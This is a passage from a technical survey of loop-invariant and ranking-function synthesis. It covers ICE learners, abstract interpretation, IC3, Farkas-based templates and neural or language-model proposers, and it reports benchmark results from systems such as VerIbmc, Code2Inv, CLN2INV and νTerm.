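The available attributes may be too coarse to separate the examples. An earlier ICE tree learner used inequalities such as x + y ≤ c with c up to some bound, and raised the bound by one whenever these could not separate the examples. Bouajjani and colleagues derive attributes from the sample instead. They merge positive examples into convex regions as long as the regions contain no negative example, and use the regions' boundaries as attributes.

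In the program above, the positive states (j, k, t) = (2, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1), together with the other possible starting states, give a region with j = 2k + 2 and 2 ≤ j ≤ 4. The equation j = 2k + 2 alone excludes the only negative state, (5, 1, 0), so the tree omits the bounds on j. A learner that proposed the region itself, bounds included, would have to enlarge it forever as j grows. Bouajjani and colleagues report that their method solved significantly more problems from a 2019 synthesis competition than three other tools and their own implementation of the earlier learner.

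The attributes a tree can test still limit what it can express briefly. In the running example, the excluded states 7, 14, …, 700 alternate with the reachable states 3, 10, …, 703, so any invariant built only from inequalities on x consists of at least 101 separate intervals.

### Programs with several unknown formulas

A pair is not always enough when the learner must find several formulas at once. Suppose that the running program calls a function, x := step(x), instead of adding 7 directly, and that we want to verify the function separately. The learner must then find both the loop invariant I and a contract C(x, x′) that describes what the function may return. Consecution becomes

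I(x) ∧ C(x, x′) ⇒ I(x′)

Suppose the learner guesses "x ≠ 700" for I and "the output exceeds the input" for C. The verifier may return the constraint that if I includes 699 and C allows the function to turn 699 into 700, then I must include 700. Since 700 is a negative example, the learner must remove 699 from I or change C to forbid that output, but the counterexample does not determine which.

*Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues, 2017) extended ICE to such counterexamples. The name comes from Horn clauses, which are implications with any number of premises and at most one conclusion. If the conclusion is negative, at least one premise must be false, and choosing the wrong one may contradict other examples. The paper's tree learner checks its choices with a Horn solver as it goes. If the attributes allow a tree that fits the sample,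 the learner always finds one in time polynomial in the number of examples.

One example program has two threads. The first adds 1 to x only after checking that x < y, the second adds 3 to y, and both variables start at zero. To prove that x ≤ y at the end, the learner must find twelve formulas: one for each of the five points in each thread, and one for each thread's effect on the other. It starts by guessing "true" for all of them, but this allows the state x = 2, y = 1, which violates x ≤ y. After several rounds it finds x ≤ y for nine of the ten program points and x < y for the point just before x increases. For the effects, it finds that the first thread leaves y unchanged and keeps x ≤ y, while the second leaves x unchanged and never decreases y.

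### When the loop terminates

If the learner can express only finitely many different formulas, the loop must end, since no candidate comes up twice. Houdini is an example.

Even with infinitely many formulas, a learner that prefers simple ones is guaranteed to find a valid invariant if its language contains one. Suppose it ranks formulas by complexity, with only finitely many no more complex than any given one, and always proposes a simplest formula that fits the sample. Löding and colleagues call this an Occam learner. Let T be a valid invariant in its language. Honest counterexamples never rule out T, so the learner never proposes anything more complex than T. That leaves finitely many formulas, and the learner never repeats one, so it must eventually propose a valid invariant.

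The learner that excluded 700, 693, 686 and so on breaks this rule if its language includes divisibility, because it keeps trying longer formulas even though "x is not divisible by 7" is available. If its language can only list exclusions, it contains no valid invariant and the loop never ends.

Löding and colleagues point out that the argument about Occam learners would still hold if the verifier answered only "yes" or "no", so it guarantees that the search ends but not that it ends quickly. They also give a method that depends on the examples themselves. The learner must find an interval that includes some required integers and excludes some forbidden ones. It first proposes the empty interval and receives a required integer p. From then on it proposes the largest interval that fits the examples so far. Each new forbidden integer it receives moves an endpoint closer to p, which can happen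 only finitely many times.

All these guarantees assume that the learner's language contains a valid invariant. If it doesn't, the loop may run forever. Shoham's result implies that, for linear formulas over the integers, no algorithm can always detect in advance that an invariant is missing, so users normally set a limit on time or rounds.

### How much a query can reveal

Feldman and colleagues asked how many queries a learner needs if it cannot read the program and must learn about its steps by sending queries. They distinguish two forms, where Tr is a single step of the system:

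- An inductiveness query, {α} Tr {α}, checks whether a step can leave α. If so, the verifier returns a pair of states.
- A Hoare query, {α} Tr {β}, checks whether every step from a state in α leads to a state in β, where α and β may differ.

ICE learners use only inductiveness queries, apart from checks against the starting and bad states. PDR-1 also uses Hoare queries, for example to check what the system can reach in one step from a starting state.

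Even Hoare queries are not enough in general. Feldman and colleagues consider systems with 2n + 3 true/false variables. Each system has its own formula φ(y, x), where y and x are n bits long. For each y in turn, the system evaluates φ(y, x) for every x. It avoids the bad state only if there is some y for which φ is true for every x. Every safe system of this kind has a short invariant, with at most 2n + 1 clauses.

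We can picture φ as a table with 2ⁿ rows, one for each y, and 2ⁿ columns, one for each x. A single step of the system depends on at most one cell. Suppose the queries are answered by an opponent who has not yet settled on φ. A single step is enough to show that a triple is false, and the opponent gives this answer whenever it can. Each such answer fixes at most one cell, and any answer of "true" already follows from the earlier ones. After fewer than 2ⁿ queries, some row has no fixed cells, so φ may be true throughout that row and the system may be safe. But every row still has at least one open cell, so φ may also be false somewhere in each row, which would make the system unsafe. No learner can tell from these answers which case holds, however much computing power it has.

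For some systems, though, the form of the query makes an exponential difference. One example is a system that can make every step except those that lead out of a suitable invariant. It can reach every state in the invariant in one step, and it has no other invariant. A Hoare query can check directly whether the system can go from the start to a given state s in one step, and so whether s belongs to the invariant. PDR-1 finds the invariant with a polynomial number of such queries.

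Inductiveness queries reveal much less about these systems. Removing steps from a system can only remove counterexamples, so a pair that refutes a candidate in the smaller system also refutes it in the larger one. The verifier may therefore give the same answers for both. A learner that was fast on the larger systems would have to be fast on all the smaller ones, including the hard systems built from φ, which is impossible. So every learner that relies on inductiveness queries needs exponentially many of them.

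Feldman and colleagues use the same reasoning to compare labelled counterexamples with unlabelled implication pairs. They show that, for one class of formulas, a learner can identify the formula with a subexponential number of candidates if each counterexample comes with its correct label, but needs exponentially many if the verifier returns implication pairs instead.

These results apply to systems with true/false variables in the worst case, where the verifier may choose the least helpful counterexample. They do not show that IC3 always beats ICE learners, and they do not apply to methods that read the program's source code, as a language model can.

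### When the verifier cannot return a true counterexample

So far every counterexample has been a real violation of an obligation. For programs with arrays, lists or trees, the obligations often contain statements such as "for all i" that no algorithm can settle in every case. Verifiers commonly replace "for all i" with a finite number of instances. If the verifier can prove the obligation from these instances alone, the obligation is true. Otherwise, the solver returns values that satisfy the chosen instances but perhaps not the others. These values may not correspond to any possible state of the program, so a learner that treated them as a true counterexample could discard a valid invariant.

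Neider and colleagues treat such a failure as information about what the verifier can prove. Their candidates combine predicates from a fixed set with "and" and "or". They assume that a verifier that cannot prove a result also cannot prove a stronger one, and that if it cannot prove something from an assumption, it cannot do so from a weaker one. ("Stronger" and "weaker" here refer only to propositional logic.)

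When a consecution check fails, let A be the conjunction of the predicates that the solver made true before the step, and B the disjunction of those it made false afterwards. The verifier cannot prove that B holds after a step from A. By the two assumptions, it will also fail on any candidate that follows from A and implies B, so the learner can skip them. Neider and colleagues show that this constraint is equivalent to an ICE implication between two lists of truth values, so existing ICE learners need no changes to use it.

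In one of their examples, a program computes the inverse B of an array A. The learner has two predicates for the end of the program:

- for every x in range, A[B[x]] = x;
- for every x in range such that inImage(x), A[B[x]] = x.

The function inImage always returns true, so the two predicates mean the same thing. But the verifier chooses its instances by matching particular terms, and it finds the instances the proof needs only when inImage appears. After a failed check, the learner drops the version without inImage, a true statement that this verifier could not prove, and the proof succeeds.

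Honesty and convergence therefore hold in a modified form. If the set of predicates is finite and some combination of them forms an invariant that the verifier can use to complete the proof, the loop will find such an invariant. The existence of a valid invariant that the verifier cannot use is not enough.

Neider and colleagues tested the method with Houdini on 82 routines that search and modify lists and trees, often with hundreds of predicates. It succeeded on all 82, and the median time was under ten seconds for most of the ten groups of routines. The predicates came from templates designed for such data structures, and conjunctions of them were enough in every case, so the result is little evidence of how the method would do on programs for which nobody has prepared suitable predicates.

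The method also needs a solver that returns values when a proof fails. If the solver runs out of time, the learner has no constraint to add and can only try another candidate.

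## Computing invariants without learning: templates, abstract interpretation and IC3

The learners described so far get information about a program only from the counterexamples that a verifier returns. Three older families of methods use no learner. Template methods and abstract interpretation calculate invariants from the program's text, while IC3 builds them from the results of solver queries about single program steps. A neural network or language model is useful as a proposer only if it finds invariants that these methods miss or find too slowly.

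### Templates and Farkas' lemma

A template fixes the shape of the invariant and leaves its numbers open. For the running program, the template could be cx + d ≤ 0, with c and d unknown. Values for c and d are hard for a solver to find because they must meet the obligations for every x. *Compositional Safety Verification with Max-SMT* (2015) explains that Farkas' lemma can turn such a problem into one of determining only whether suitable numbers exist.

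The lemma is about linear inequalities over the real numbers. If a list of these inequalities has a solution, then the list implies a further linear inequality exactly when one can derive it by multiplying the listed inequalities by non-negative numbers, adding the results and loosening the bound. For example, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 5 imply x + 2y ≤ 13, because the first plus twice the second gives x + 2y ≤ 12.

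Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma, in *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving*, published in 2003, used the lemma to calculate invariants. In the running program, initiation requires 3c + d ≤ 0. Consecution requires that cx + d ≤ 0 imply c(x + 7) + d ≤ 0. By the lemma, there must be non-negative numbers μ and λ such that

c(x + 7) + d = μ(cx + d) − λ

for every x. The coefficients of x must therefore agree, and so must the constants:

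- c = μc
- 7c + d = μd − λ

If c is 0, the formula says nothing about x. Otherwise μ = 1, so 7c = −λ and c is negative. We can scale it to −1, which turns the template into x ≥ d, and initiation then requires d ≤ 3. The strongest invariant of this shape is x ≥ 3. (The lemma has a separate case for lists that no values satisfy, but any invariant here includes x = 3.)

This invariant does not exclude 700, and adding more inequalities on x would not help, because any conjunction of linear inequalities that holds at 3 and at 703 also holds at every number in between. The method succeeds if somebody first adds the step counter k to the program, but it does not add the counter itself. With the template c₁x + c₂k + d = 0, initiation gives 3c₁ + d = 0 and consecution gives 7c₁ + c₂ = 0, so x = 7k + 3.

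A program with two variables shows what the calculation can do. In an example from Colón and colleagues, i starts at 2 and j at 0. Each pass either adds 4 to i, or adds 2 to i and 1 to j. For the template c₁i + c₂j + d ≤ 0, the useful solutions satisfy

- 2c₁ + d ≤ 0, from initiation;
- 4c₁ ≤ 0, from the first kind of pass;
- 2c₁ + c₂ ≤ 0, from the second.

All the solutions follow from two invariants, j ≥ 0 and i ≥ 2j + 2.

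The method finds every inductive formula of the chosen shape, but its constraints are hard to solve. They contain the product μc of two unknowns, so they are non-linear even though the program and the template are linear. Algorithms can solve such constraints over the reals, but their running time can grow exponentially. For a model of a moving robot with three variables, the intermediate result was too large to simplify, and Colón and colleagues had to look for invariants with at most two variables at a time.

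For the same reason, they usually search for one inequality at a time, add what they find to the description of the program, and search again. This can find a conjunction piece by piece. In the earlier program, where x and y start at 1 and each step replaces both with x + y, neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive alone. But x + y ≥ 2 is inductive, since each step doubles the sum. Once it has been added, the second search can find y ≥ 1.

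Other templates are more expressive. *Non-linear Loop Invariant Generation using Gröbner Bases* (Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna) uses polynomial equations, and *SMT-Based Array Invariant Generation* (Larraz, Rodríguez-Carbonell and Rubio) uses statements about all elements of an array. For continuous systems, a common template is a polynomial that is a sum of squares.

### Abstract interpretation

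Abstract interpretation runs the program on sets of states instead of single states. Since these sets can be arbitrarily complicated, the analyser uses only a family of simple sets, known as an abstract domain, and replaces each result with a member of the family that contains it. In the interval domain, every variable has a lower and an upper bound. The running program then produces these values of x at the top of the loop:

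| Passes | Interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | [3, 3] |
| 1 | [3, 10] |
| 2 | [3, 17] |

The upper bound would rise forever. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977), the field's founding paper, includes methods that reach an approximate answer in finitely many steps when plain iteration would not end. The best known is widening. In its simplest form, the analyser compares two successive intervals, keeps any bound that has not moved, and replaces any that has with infinity. Here this gives [3, ∞). Another pass gives [10, ∞), which lies inside [3, ∞), so the analysis stops with x ≥ 3.

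Widening can overshoot, and a further pass, called narrowing, sometimes tightens the result. Suppose the loop runs only while x < 100. Widening still gives [3, ∞), but only values up to 99 enter the loop body, so recomputing the interval gives [3, 106]. This is still wider than necessary, because the largest value x takes is 101.

Intervals cannot prove that x never equals 700, for the same reason that linear templates in x could not, but the congruence domain can. Each set in this domain contains either a single number or all integers that leave a given remainder when divided by a given modulus. The analysis starts with 3 and reaches 10 after one pass. These differ by 7, so the smallest set in the domain that contains both is "remainder 3 modulo 7". Adding 7 does not change this set, so the analysis stops with exactly the invariant needed for the proof. It does so without widening, because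 whenever a remainder set grows, its new modulus is a smaller divisor of the old one, which can happen only finitely often.

However, congruences do not express order, so they cannot prove x > 0. *Non-Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* (Miné, 2022) covers the interval and congruence domains, as well as reduced products, which combine domains so that each can tighten the other's results. In the loop that stops at 100, the intervals give x ≤ 106 and the congruences give remainder 3 modulo 7. Together they imply the exact bound, x ≤ 101.

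Some properties need a relation between variables. In 1978 Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced an analysis based on polyhedra, the sets that conjunctions of linear inequalities describe. The lecture notes *Abstract Interpretation* (2021) apply it to insertion sort on an array T. At the start of the inner loop's body, the analysis finds

1 ≤ i ≤ T.length − 1 and 0 ≤ j ≤ i − 1

The body reads T[j] and writes T[j+1]. Since j + 1 ≤ i ≤ T.length − 1, both positions lie inside the array. Intervals cannot express the relation j + 1 ≤ i.

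Polyhedra also need widening, which can lose simple facts. In one program from Colón and colleagues, i starts at 1 and increases by 1 on each pass, while two other variables also change. They report that their template method finds i ≥ 1 at the first attempt, but the 1978 analysis misses it. The presence of the other two variables weakens the 1978 analysis's result, even though they don't affect i.

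### IC3

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability or PDR, starts from the property and adds only the facts it needs. Its simplified form PDR-1 looks only one step ahead, so on the running program it could wrongly exclude reachable states. The full algorithm avoids this by keeping a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, known as frames. F₀ describes the starting states. Each later frame Fᵢ includes every state reachable in at most i steps, and possibly others. A simplified version works as follows:

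1. Ask the solver whether a step from the last frame can lead to a bad state. If so, it returns a state s from which this happens.
2. Ask whether a step from the previous frame can lead to s. If so, try to exclude that predecessor first, one frame earlier. If the chain goes back to a starting state, it is a real violation.
3. If no step leads to s, find a more general formula that excludes s but no state reachable in one step from the previous frame. Add this lemma to the frame, and to the earlier ones.
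4. When no step from the last frame leads to a bad state, add a new frame. Copy into it every lemma that still holds after a step. If two neighbouring frames become equal, stop, because that frame is an inductive invariant.

In the running program, F₀ is x = 3 and F₁ begins as x ≠ 700. The solver returns 693, which no step from 3 can reach. The lemma must exclude 693 and include 3 and 10.

Suppose the algorithm chooses x ≤ 10. Longer runs exceed this bound, but it applies only to F₁. It does not carry over to F₂, since 10 leads to 17, and the algorithm may next choose x ≤ 17. PDR never commits to a particular generalisation, as Feldman and colleagues put it, so a bad choice slows the search but does not make it fail.

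With upper bounds alone, though, the search gets stuck at F₉₉. This frame must include the reachable state 696, so no upper bound can exclude 693. The algorithm would have to exclude the multiples of 7 one by one, like a learner that does not generalise.

If the algorithm can use divisibility, it may instead choose "x is not divisible by 7" as its first lemma. The lemma carries over to F₂, the two frames become equal, and the proof is complete.

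### What each method guarantees

| | Templates with Farkas' lemma | Abstract interpretation | IC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stop? | Yes in principle, but solving may take too long | Yes, with widening if necessary | Yes for finite-state systems, otherwise perhaps not |
| Is the answer the best in its language? | It can describe every inductive formula of the chosen shape | Not necessarily, since widening may overshoot | It looks only for an invariant strong enough for the property |
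| What if the property is false? | It finds no proof | It raises an alarm but normally gives no violating run | It can return a violating run |
| Cost | Exponential in the worst case | Low for intervals, much higher for polyhedra | Many solver queries, exponentially many in the worst case |

The guarantee for finite-state systems can be of little practical use. For example, the running program is finite-state if its integers are 32-bit and wrap round, but IC3 would have to build a chain of more than 3.6 billion steps to report the violation.

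The methods also differ in why they are sound. An abstract interpreter is sound by construction because each of its operations must return a set that contains all the real results. The final set therefore contains every reachable state and needs no separate check. Miné (2017) presents the theory behind this guarantee in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, and reports that the aviation, car and space industries routinely use such analysers. A template method is sound because any solution to its constraints meets the obligations, and IC3 is sound because its final frame meets them.

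These statements are about the algorithms, and their implementations may contain bugs. Users who don't want to trust a large analyser can treat it as a proposer and give its invariant to a verifier. Checking the invariant x mod 7 = 3 takes three short queries.

The guarantees hold only within the chosen formula language. Colón and colleagues point out that some linear programs have true linear invariants that no linear inductive formula can prove. Programs that build lists and trees in memory need formulas about pointers and the shape of data, which no numerical domain can supply, however precise.

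### Where a learned proposer can help

If the invariant language is fixed and a symbolic method can find every invariant in it, a learned proposer can at most save time. For example, the template calculation showed that x ≥ 3 is the strongest linear inequality on x that is an invariant of the running example, so a neural network cannot find a stronger one.

A learned proposer can contribute more by choosing the language in which invariants are expressed. The congruence domain proved the running example at once, but only because someone had already built that domain and enabled it. A language model can write `x % 7 == 3` after reading the program, and for another program it might propose a disjunction, a product of two variables or a new counter. Learning alone doesn't provide this advantage, since data-driven methods also depend on the choice of attributes, which Bouajjani and colleagues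 call a crucial issue.

### Calling a model only when symbolic methods fail

These strengths suggest trying symbolic methods first and calling a model only for what remains. *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* explored a combination of a symbolic tool and a language model. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, built a newer system, VerIbmc, for C programs. It uses the verifier ESBMC and language models that run on a local machine, and works in three phases:

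- Phase 0 runs ESBMC on the program without any invariant.
- Phase 1 lists simple comparisons between two variables, or between a variable and a constant from the program. ESBMC tests whether each is inductive, and VerIbmc then tries to prove the program with all those that pass.
- Phase 2 asks a language model for an invariant, checks it, and repeats if necessary.

With V variables and C constants, Phase 1 tests at most 6(V² + VC) comparisons per loop, so it always ends. It is weaker than Houdini on the same pool because it tests each comparison alone and discards conditions that are inductive only together. It could not prove the running example, since comparisons can establish x ≥ 3 but cannot exclude x = 700.

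One of the paper's examples shows how the phases work together:

```
x := 1,  y := any integer
while x <= 10:   y := 10 − x,  x := x + 1
y < 10 must hold at the end
```

Phase 1 finds x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0, which are not enough. The model may then propose "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". This is false because y can start with any value. VerIbmc tests the two parts separately, discards y = 0, and keeps "x = 1 or x + y = 11", which is inductive. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so y = 11 − x is at most 0, and the proof succeeds. Phase 1 could not have found this invariant because it cannot express the "or" or the sum.

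After a failed attempt, the next prompt lists which conditions ESBMC has proved, refuted or left undecided. Pirzada and colleagues also tried adding concrete counterexamples to the prompt, but this did not improve results and often made them worse, especially with small models.

They tested five models on 520 programs with a limit of 600 seconds each, and excluded 21 programs because of unavoidable integer overflow. The other 499 divide as follows:

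| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Phase 0 was enough | 114 |
| Phase 1 was enough | 75 |
| At least one configuration succeeded with a model's help | 248 |
| No configuration succeeded | 62 |

So 189 programs, or 38%, needed no language model. The best single configuration, which used GPT-OSS-120B, solved 431.

Pirzada and colleagues also ran VerIbmc without Phase 1 and without splitting the model's proposals into parts. The strongest model then solved 428 programs. The full version solved 431 in its best run and 428 in each of the other two, so the symbolic help made no clear difference to the number solved. Excluding proofs valid only for unlimited integers, the total was 414 both with and without Phase 1. Without Phase 1, the model found its own proofs for the 75 programs that Phase 1 solves. Phase 1 also did not save time with this model. The full version took 5.2 hours in total, and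 the reduced version took 4.7.

The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 307 programs to 342 in its best run, and to 332 and 334 in the others. This gain may come from Phase 1, from splitting the proposals, or from both, since the comparison changed both at once.

The results also somewhat support the idea that models help by widening the language. On 50 programs that need non-linear arithmetic, CPAchecker, the best of the conventional verifiers in the comparison, solved 8, and VerIbmc's best configuration solved 41. On 154 programs from a software verification competition, which include arrays, pointers and nested loops, the difference was much smaller, 76 against 85. All the programs were public, so the models may have seen some of them, or their invariants, during training. Pirzada and colleagues did not check whether they had.

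It is also unclear whether some of the proofs hold for C's machine integers. Pirzada and colleagues count 14 of the 431 successes as valid only for unlimited integers, which implies that the rest hold for machine integers too. But they also list as a limitation that the pipeline reasoned about unlimited integers and did not check for overflow. They suggest rechecking accepted invariants with exact machine arithmetic, which would settle the question without calling a model again.

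## Neural networks that propose loop invariants and ranking functions

Before language models could write invariants on request, researchers trained neural networks specifically for the task. Some take the program's text as input and output a formula, while others fit a formula using only states recorded while the program runs.

### Code2Inv

Si, Dai and colleagues, in *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, presented Code2Inv in 2018. One of their examples is

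```
x := −50,  y := any integer
while x < 0:   x := x + y,  then y := y + 1
y > 0 must hold at the end
```

The invariant "x < 0 or y > 0" proves the property. Consecution could fail only on an iteration that raises x to 0 or more, but such an iteration must have added a positive y to x, and y stays positive because it then grows by 1.

Code2Inv first turns the program into a graph. Each statement becomes a small tree, and extra edges connect consecutive statements and occurrences of the same variable. A graph neural network assigns each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. The numbers for a variable can therefore reflect where the program changes it.

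A second network, the policy, builds the formula one comparison at a time. At each step it picks a comparison, such as x < 0, and either attaches it to the current group with "or" or starts a new group with "and". Both choices depend on the formula so far and on the parts of the graph it weights most heavily at that step. A grammar rules out malformed formulas.

Code2Inv trains without correct invariants to learn from, so its policy learns by trial and error. If only valid invariants were rewarded, the reward would almost always be zero, so Code2Inv also gives partial rewards. A complete formula gets a higher reward if it fails at a later obligation, and if it agrees with more of the counterexamples collected so far. These partial rewards can mislead the policy. In the running program, for example, x > 0 fails at a later obligation than x ≠ 700 but is no closer to a proof.

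Si and colleagues reported that Code2Inv solved 106 of 133 problems, while an ICE decision-tree learner solved 100. Code2Inv also made far fewer solver calls. It needed 26 calls for the example above, while LoopInvGen, a search-based tool, made 1,119 before crashing.

### Continuous logic networks

Ryan, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *CLN2INV*, fit formulas to recorded states instead. Their example is

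```
t := 10,  u := 0
while t ≠ 0:   t := t − 1,  u := u + 2
u = 20 must hold at the end
```

Suppose the template is at + bu = c. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights a, b and c slightly in whatever direction improves a score. An ordinary formula gives no such direction, since it is simply true or false. A continuous logic network replaces its truth value with a number between 0 and 1:

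| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| p ≥ q | 1/(1 + e^(−B(p − q + ε))) |
| F and G | F · G |
| F or G | F + G − F · G |
| not F | 1 − F |

Here B is large and ε is small and positive. With B = 20 and ε = 0.2, the value of p ≥ q is 0.98 when p = q and about 0.0000001 when p is 1 less than q. For the equality p = q, the network uses a bell curve, exp(−(p − q)²/2σ²), which reaches 1 only when the two sides are equal.

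Training adjusts a, b and c until the formula's value is close to 1 at every recorded state: (10, 0), (9, 2), (8, 4) and so on. The trained weights approximate the invariant's coefficients but are rarely exact. Suppose training ends with t + 0.499u = 10.003. This equation is false in the first state, where the left side is 10, even though the network's value there is above 0.999 with σ = 0.1. Rounding gives t + u/2 = 10, or 2t + u = 20, which is the right invariant.

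Rounding changes the formula that the network learned, and the new formula may not be true. Ryan and colleagues prove that the network's values agree with ordinary logic in the limit, as ε shrinks and B · ε grows, but this theorem does not cover rounding or unrecorded states. For example, x ≤ 73 fits all the data recorded after ten passes of the running program. Z3 therefore checks the rounded formula against the usual three obligations.

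The original network needs a template that fixes where "and" and "or" appear. Yao, Ryan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks (Extended Version)*, made this choice part of training. Each part F of a conjunction gets a gate g between 0 and 1 and contributes

1 + g(F − 1)

to the product. If g = 1, this is F. If g = 0, it is 1, so F has no effect. After training, the system keeps the parts whose gates are above 0.5. Closing every gate would give a perfect score to an empty formula, so the training penalises closed gates.

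They also changed the function for inequalities. The original function gives its highest values when p is far above q, which encourages loose bounds that are true but useless. The new one peaks at p = q, falling slowly as p rises above q and steeply as p drops below it. With Yao and colleagues' example constants, it is 0.5 when p exceeds q by 5, and 0.2 when p falls short by 1. Since a tight bound may fit only the recorded states, the system adds Z3's counterexamples to the data and retrains.

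For non-linear invariants, the network receives products such as y² and y³ as extra inputs. Large powers then drown out small ones. Consider a loop that starts with x = y = 0 and on each pass adds 1 to y and then y³ to x. Its invariant is 4x = y⁴ + 2y³ + y², but after five passes y⁴ is already 625 while y is 5, which makes the coefficients of the smaller terms hard to learn. Yao and colleagues therefore also run the loop from other starting values, such as x₀ = −1 and y₀ = −0.6, and learn an equation that includes them:

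4x − y⁴ − 2y³ − y² = 4x₀ − y₀⁴ − 2y₀³ − y₀²

Setting x₀ and y₀ to zero gives the invariant of the original loop.

### How these networks compare with later methods

CLN2INV solved all 124 of Code2Inv's problems that remained after Ryan and colleagues removed nine whose properties were false, averaging 1.1 seconds per problem. In the same test, LoopInvGen solved 104 and Code2Inv 90. Code2Inv made far fewer solver calls per problem than LoopInvGen (an average of 17, compared with 3,605) but took longer (267 seconds, compared with 45).

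Much of CLN2INV's success came from its fixed templates, which solved 91 of the 124 problems with training switched off. The gated version is better evidence that the networks themselves help, since it solved 26 of 27 non-linear problems, three more than earlier work.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LimICE*, compared both systems with newer ones, allowing 600 seconds per problem. Their own system asks a language model for parts of an invariant and falls back on an ICE decision-tree learner. The numbers solved were:

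| System | Code2Inv's problems (133) | Newer problems (180) | Competition problems (54) | Total (367) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Inv | 106 | 85 | 4 | 195 |
| CLN2INV | 120 | 94 | 2 | 216 |
| ICE decision trees | 128 | 111 | 8 | 247 |
| LimICE | 133 | 179 | 37 | 349 |

The decision-tree learner uses no neural network, yet it beat both trained networks on every set. CLN2INV fell from 90% on the older problems to 52% and 4% on the others, which suggests that its templates suited the problems it was developed on. CLN2INV was still the fastest system, at 0.2 seconds per solved problem against 15.2 for LimICE. Fan and colleagues corrected errors in the older problems and adapted the 54 competition problems, so the exact totals depend partly on their choices, but the gap is large.

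*Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that three OpenAI reasoning models, combined with Z3, solved all 133 of Code2Inv's problems, but this result needs more caution. If nine of the properties are false, no valid invariant exists for those nine, and the paper doesn't mention repairing them. The paper also prints a query that asserts the negations of all three obligations before a single check, so Z3 would search for values that violate all three at once. The candidate "true" would then pass for every program, because it can never violate initiation. However, the text describes separate checks, and the software may well perform them.

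### A network as a ranking function

In the systems above, the network produces a formula and then plays no further part. For termination, the network can itself be the certificate. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, use this loop over the integers:

```
while x < y or x < z:   x := x + 1
```

No linear function of x, y and z works. The obvious candidate y + z − x falls on every pass, but it has no lower bound, because y and z may start at any values. A function that does work is

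f(x, y, z) = max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0)

The function f is a neural network with two neurons, each of which computes a linear expression and replaces negative results with zero. Giacobbe and colleagues fix the output weights at non-negative values, so f can never be negative, and training only has to make f decrease on each loop iteration.

Their tool, νTerm, runs the program on random inputs and records the variables each time a run reaches the top of the loop. For each pair of consecutive records o and o′, the loss is

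max(f(o′) − f(o) + δ, 0)

where δ is a fixed positive number, here 1. The loss is zero if f falls by at least δ, and training minimises the average over all pairs. Suppose the network so far computes only max(z − x, 0). On a run that starts at (5, −3, 10), this falls from 5 to 0 in steps of 1, so every loss is zero. On a run that starts at (−2, 3, −5), it stays at 0 for all five passes, and each pair has a loss of 1. Training can remove this loss by giving the other neuron the value max(y − x, 0).

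A solver then checks the fall for all integers, not just the recorded ones:

(x < y or x < z) ∧ x′ = x + 1 ∧ y′ = y ∧ z′ = z ⇒ f(x′, y′, z′) ≤ f(x, y, z) − δ

If this holds, the loop stops after at most f/δ passes, where f is the starting value. If it doesn't hold, νTerm gives up without retraining on the counterexample.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested νTerm on 110 terminating programs from existing collections and on 14 that they wrote to show the tools' strengths and weaknesses. Each tool had 60 seconds per program. The νTerm results are averages over five runs with a seven-neuron network.

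| Tool | Existing programs (110) | New programs (14) |
|---|---|---|
| νTerm | 84.2 | 13 |
| AProVE | 98 | 3 |
| Ultimate | 95 | 1 |
| DynamiTe | 77 | 7 |

The symbolic tools AProVE and Ultimate were clearly better than νTerm on the existing programs. νTerm did better only on the new ones, whose loop conditions are non-linear, contain "or", or both. The result shows that there are programs on which νTerm does better, but not how common they are in ordinary software.

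One of the new programs starts with a = 0 and adds 1 to a while 4a² ≤ n. νTerm proves termination with the ranking function max(n − a + 1, 0), which is correct for the unlimited integers that the solver assumes. But the program is written in Java, and if n is a 32-bit integer with the largest possible value, no 32-bit result can exceed it, so the loop runs forever.

Other failures come from the data or the network. The loop "while x > 0 do x := −2x + 10" runs more than once only if x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and random inputs rarely include these values. Networks of this kind cannot express whether a number is even, and one of the existing programs requires this.

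Sometimes the network finds a correct ranking function that the solver cannot confirm. Suppose i and j start equal, and the loop "while i < 100" adds 1 to i and then copies i to j. The function 100 − j falls in every real run, but the solver also checks states that no run reaches, such as i = 50 and j = 90. From that state, j drops to 51 and the function rises. The proof needs the invariant i = j to exclude such states. νTerm looks for such invariants only among conditions that already appear in the program, so a better invariant proposer would help too.

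### When one number is not enough

Some loops terminate although no single integer-valued ranking function exists:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0, do one of these:
    x := x − 1,  y := any integer
    y := y − 1
```

Suppose r is a ranking function, and let N be its value at x = 2, y = 1. Since r is positive whenever the loop continues and falls by at least 1 on each pass, the loop can make at most N passes from there. But the first pass may set x to 1 and y to N + 1, after which y can count down for another N + 1 passes, which contradicts the bound.

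The ordered pair (x, y) is a lexicographic ranking function for the loop. Lexicographic order compares pairs as a dictionary compares words, so (x′, y′) is smaller than (x, y) if x′ < x, or if x′ = x and y′ < y. Each pass makes the pair smaller. While the loop runs, x can decrease only finitely many times, and y can decrease only finitely many times between decreases in x, so the loop must stop.

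νTerm can learn such functions for nested loops by giving the network one output per loop. On each pass of loop number i, output i must fall by δ, and the outputs of the loops outside it must not rise. Inner outputs may rise when an outer loop makes a pass, just as y may rise when x falls. In one example, the outer loop raises i to k, and the inner loop raises j from 0 to i. The outputs max(k − i, 0) and max(i − j, 0) prove termination. The loop with x and y is outside νTerm's scope as it stands, since νTerm assumes deterministic programs and assigns outputs to loops, not to the branches of one loop. Checking the pair is easy, however, and a language model could simply write it down for a solver to check.

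### Random choices and temporal properties

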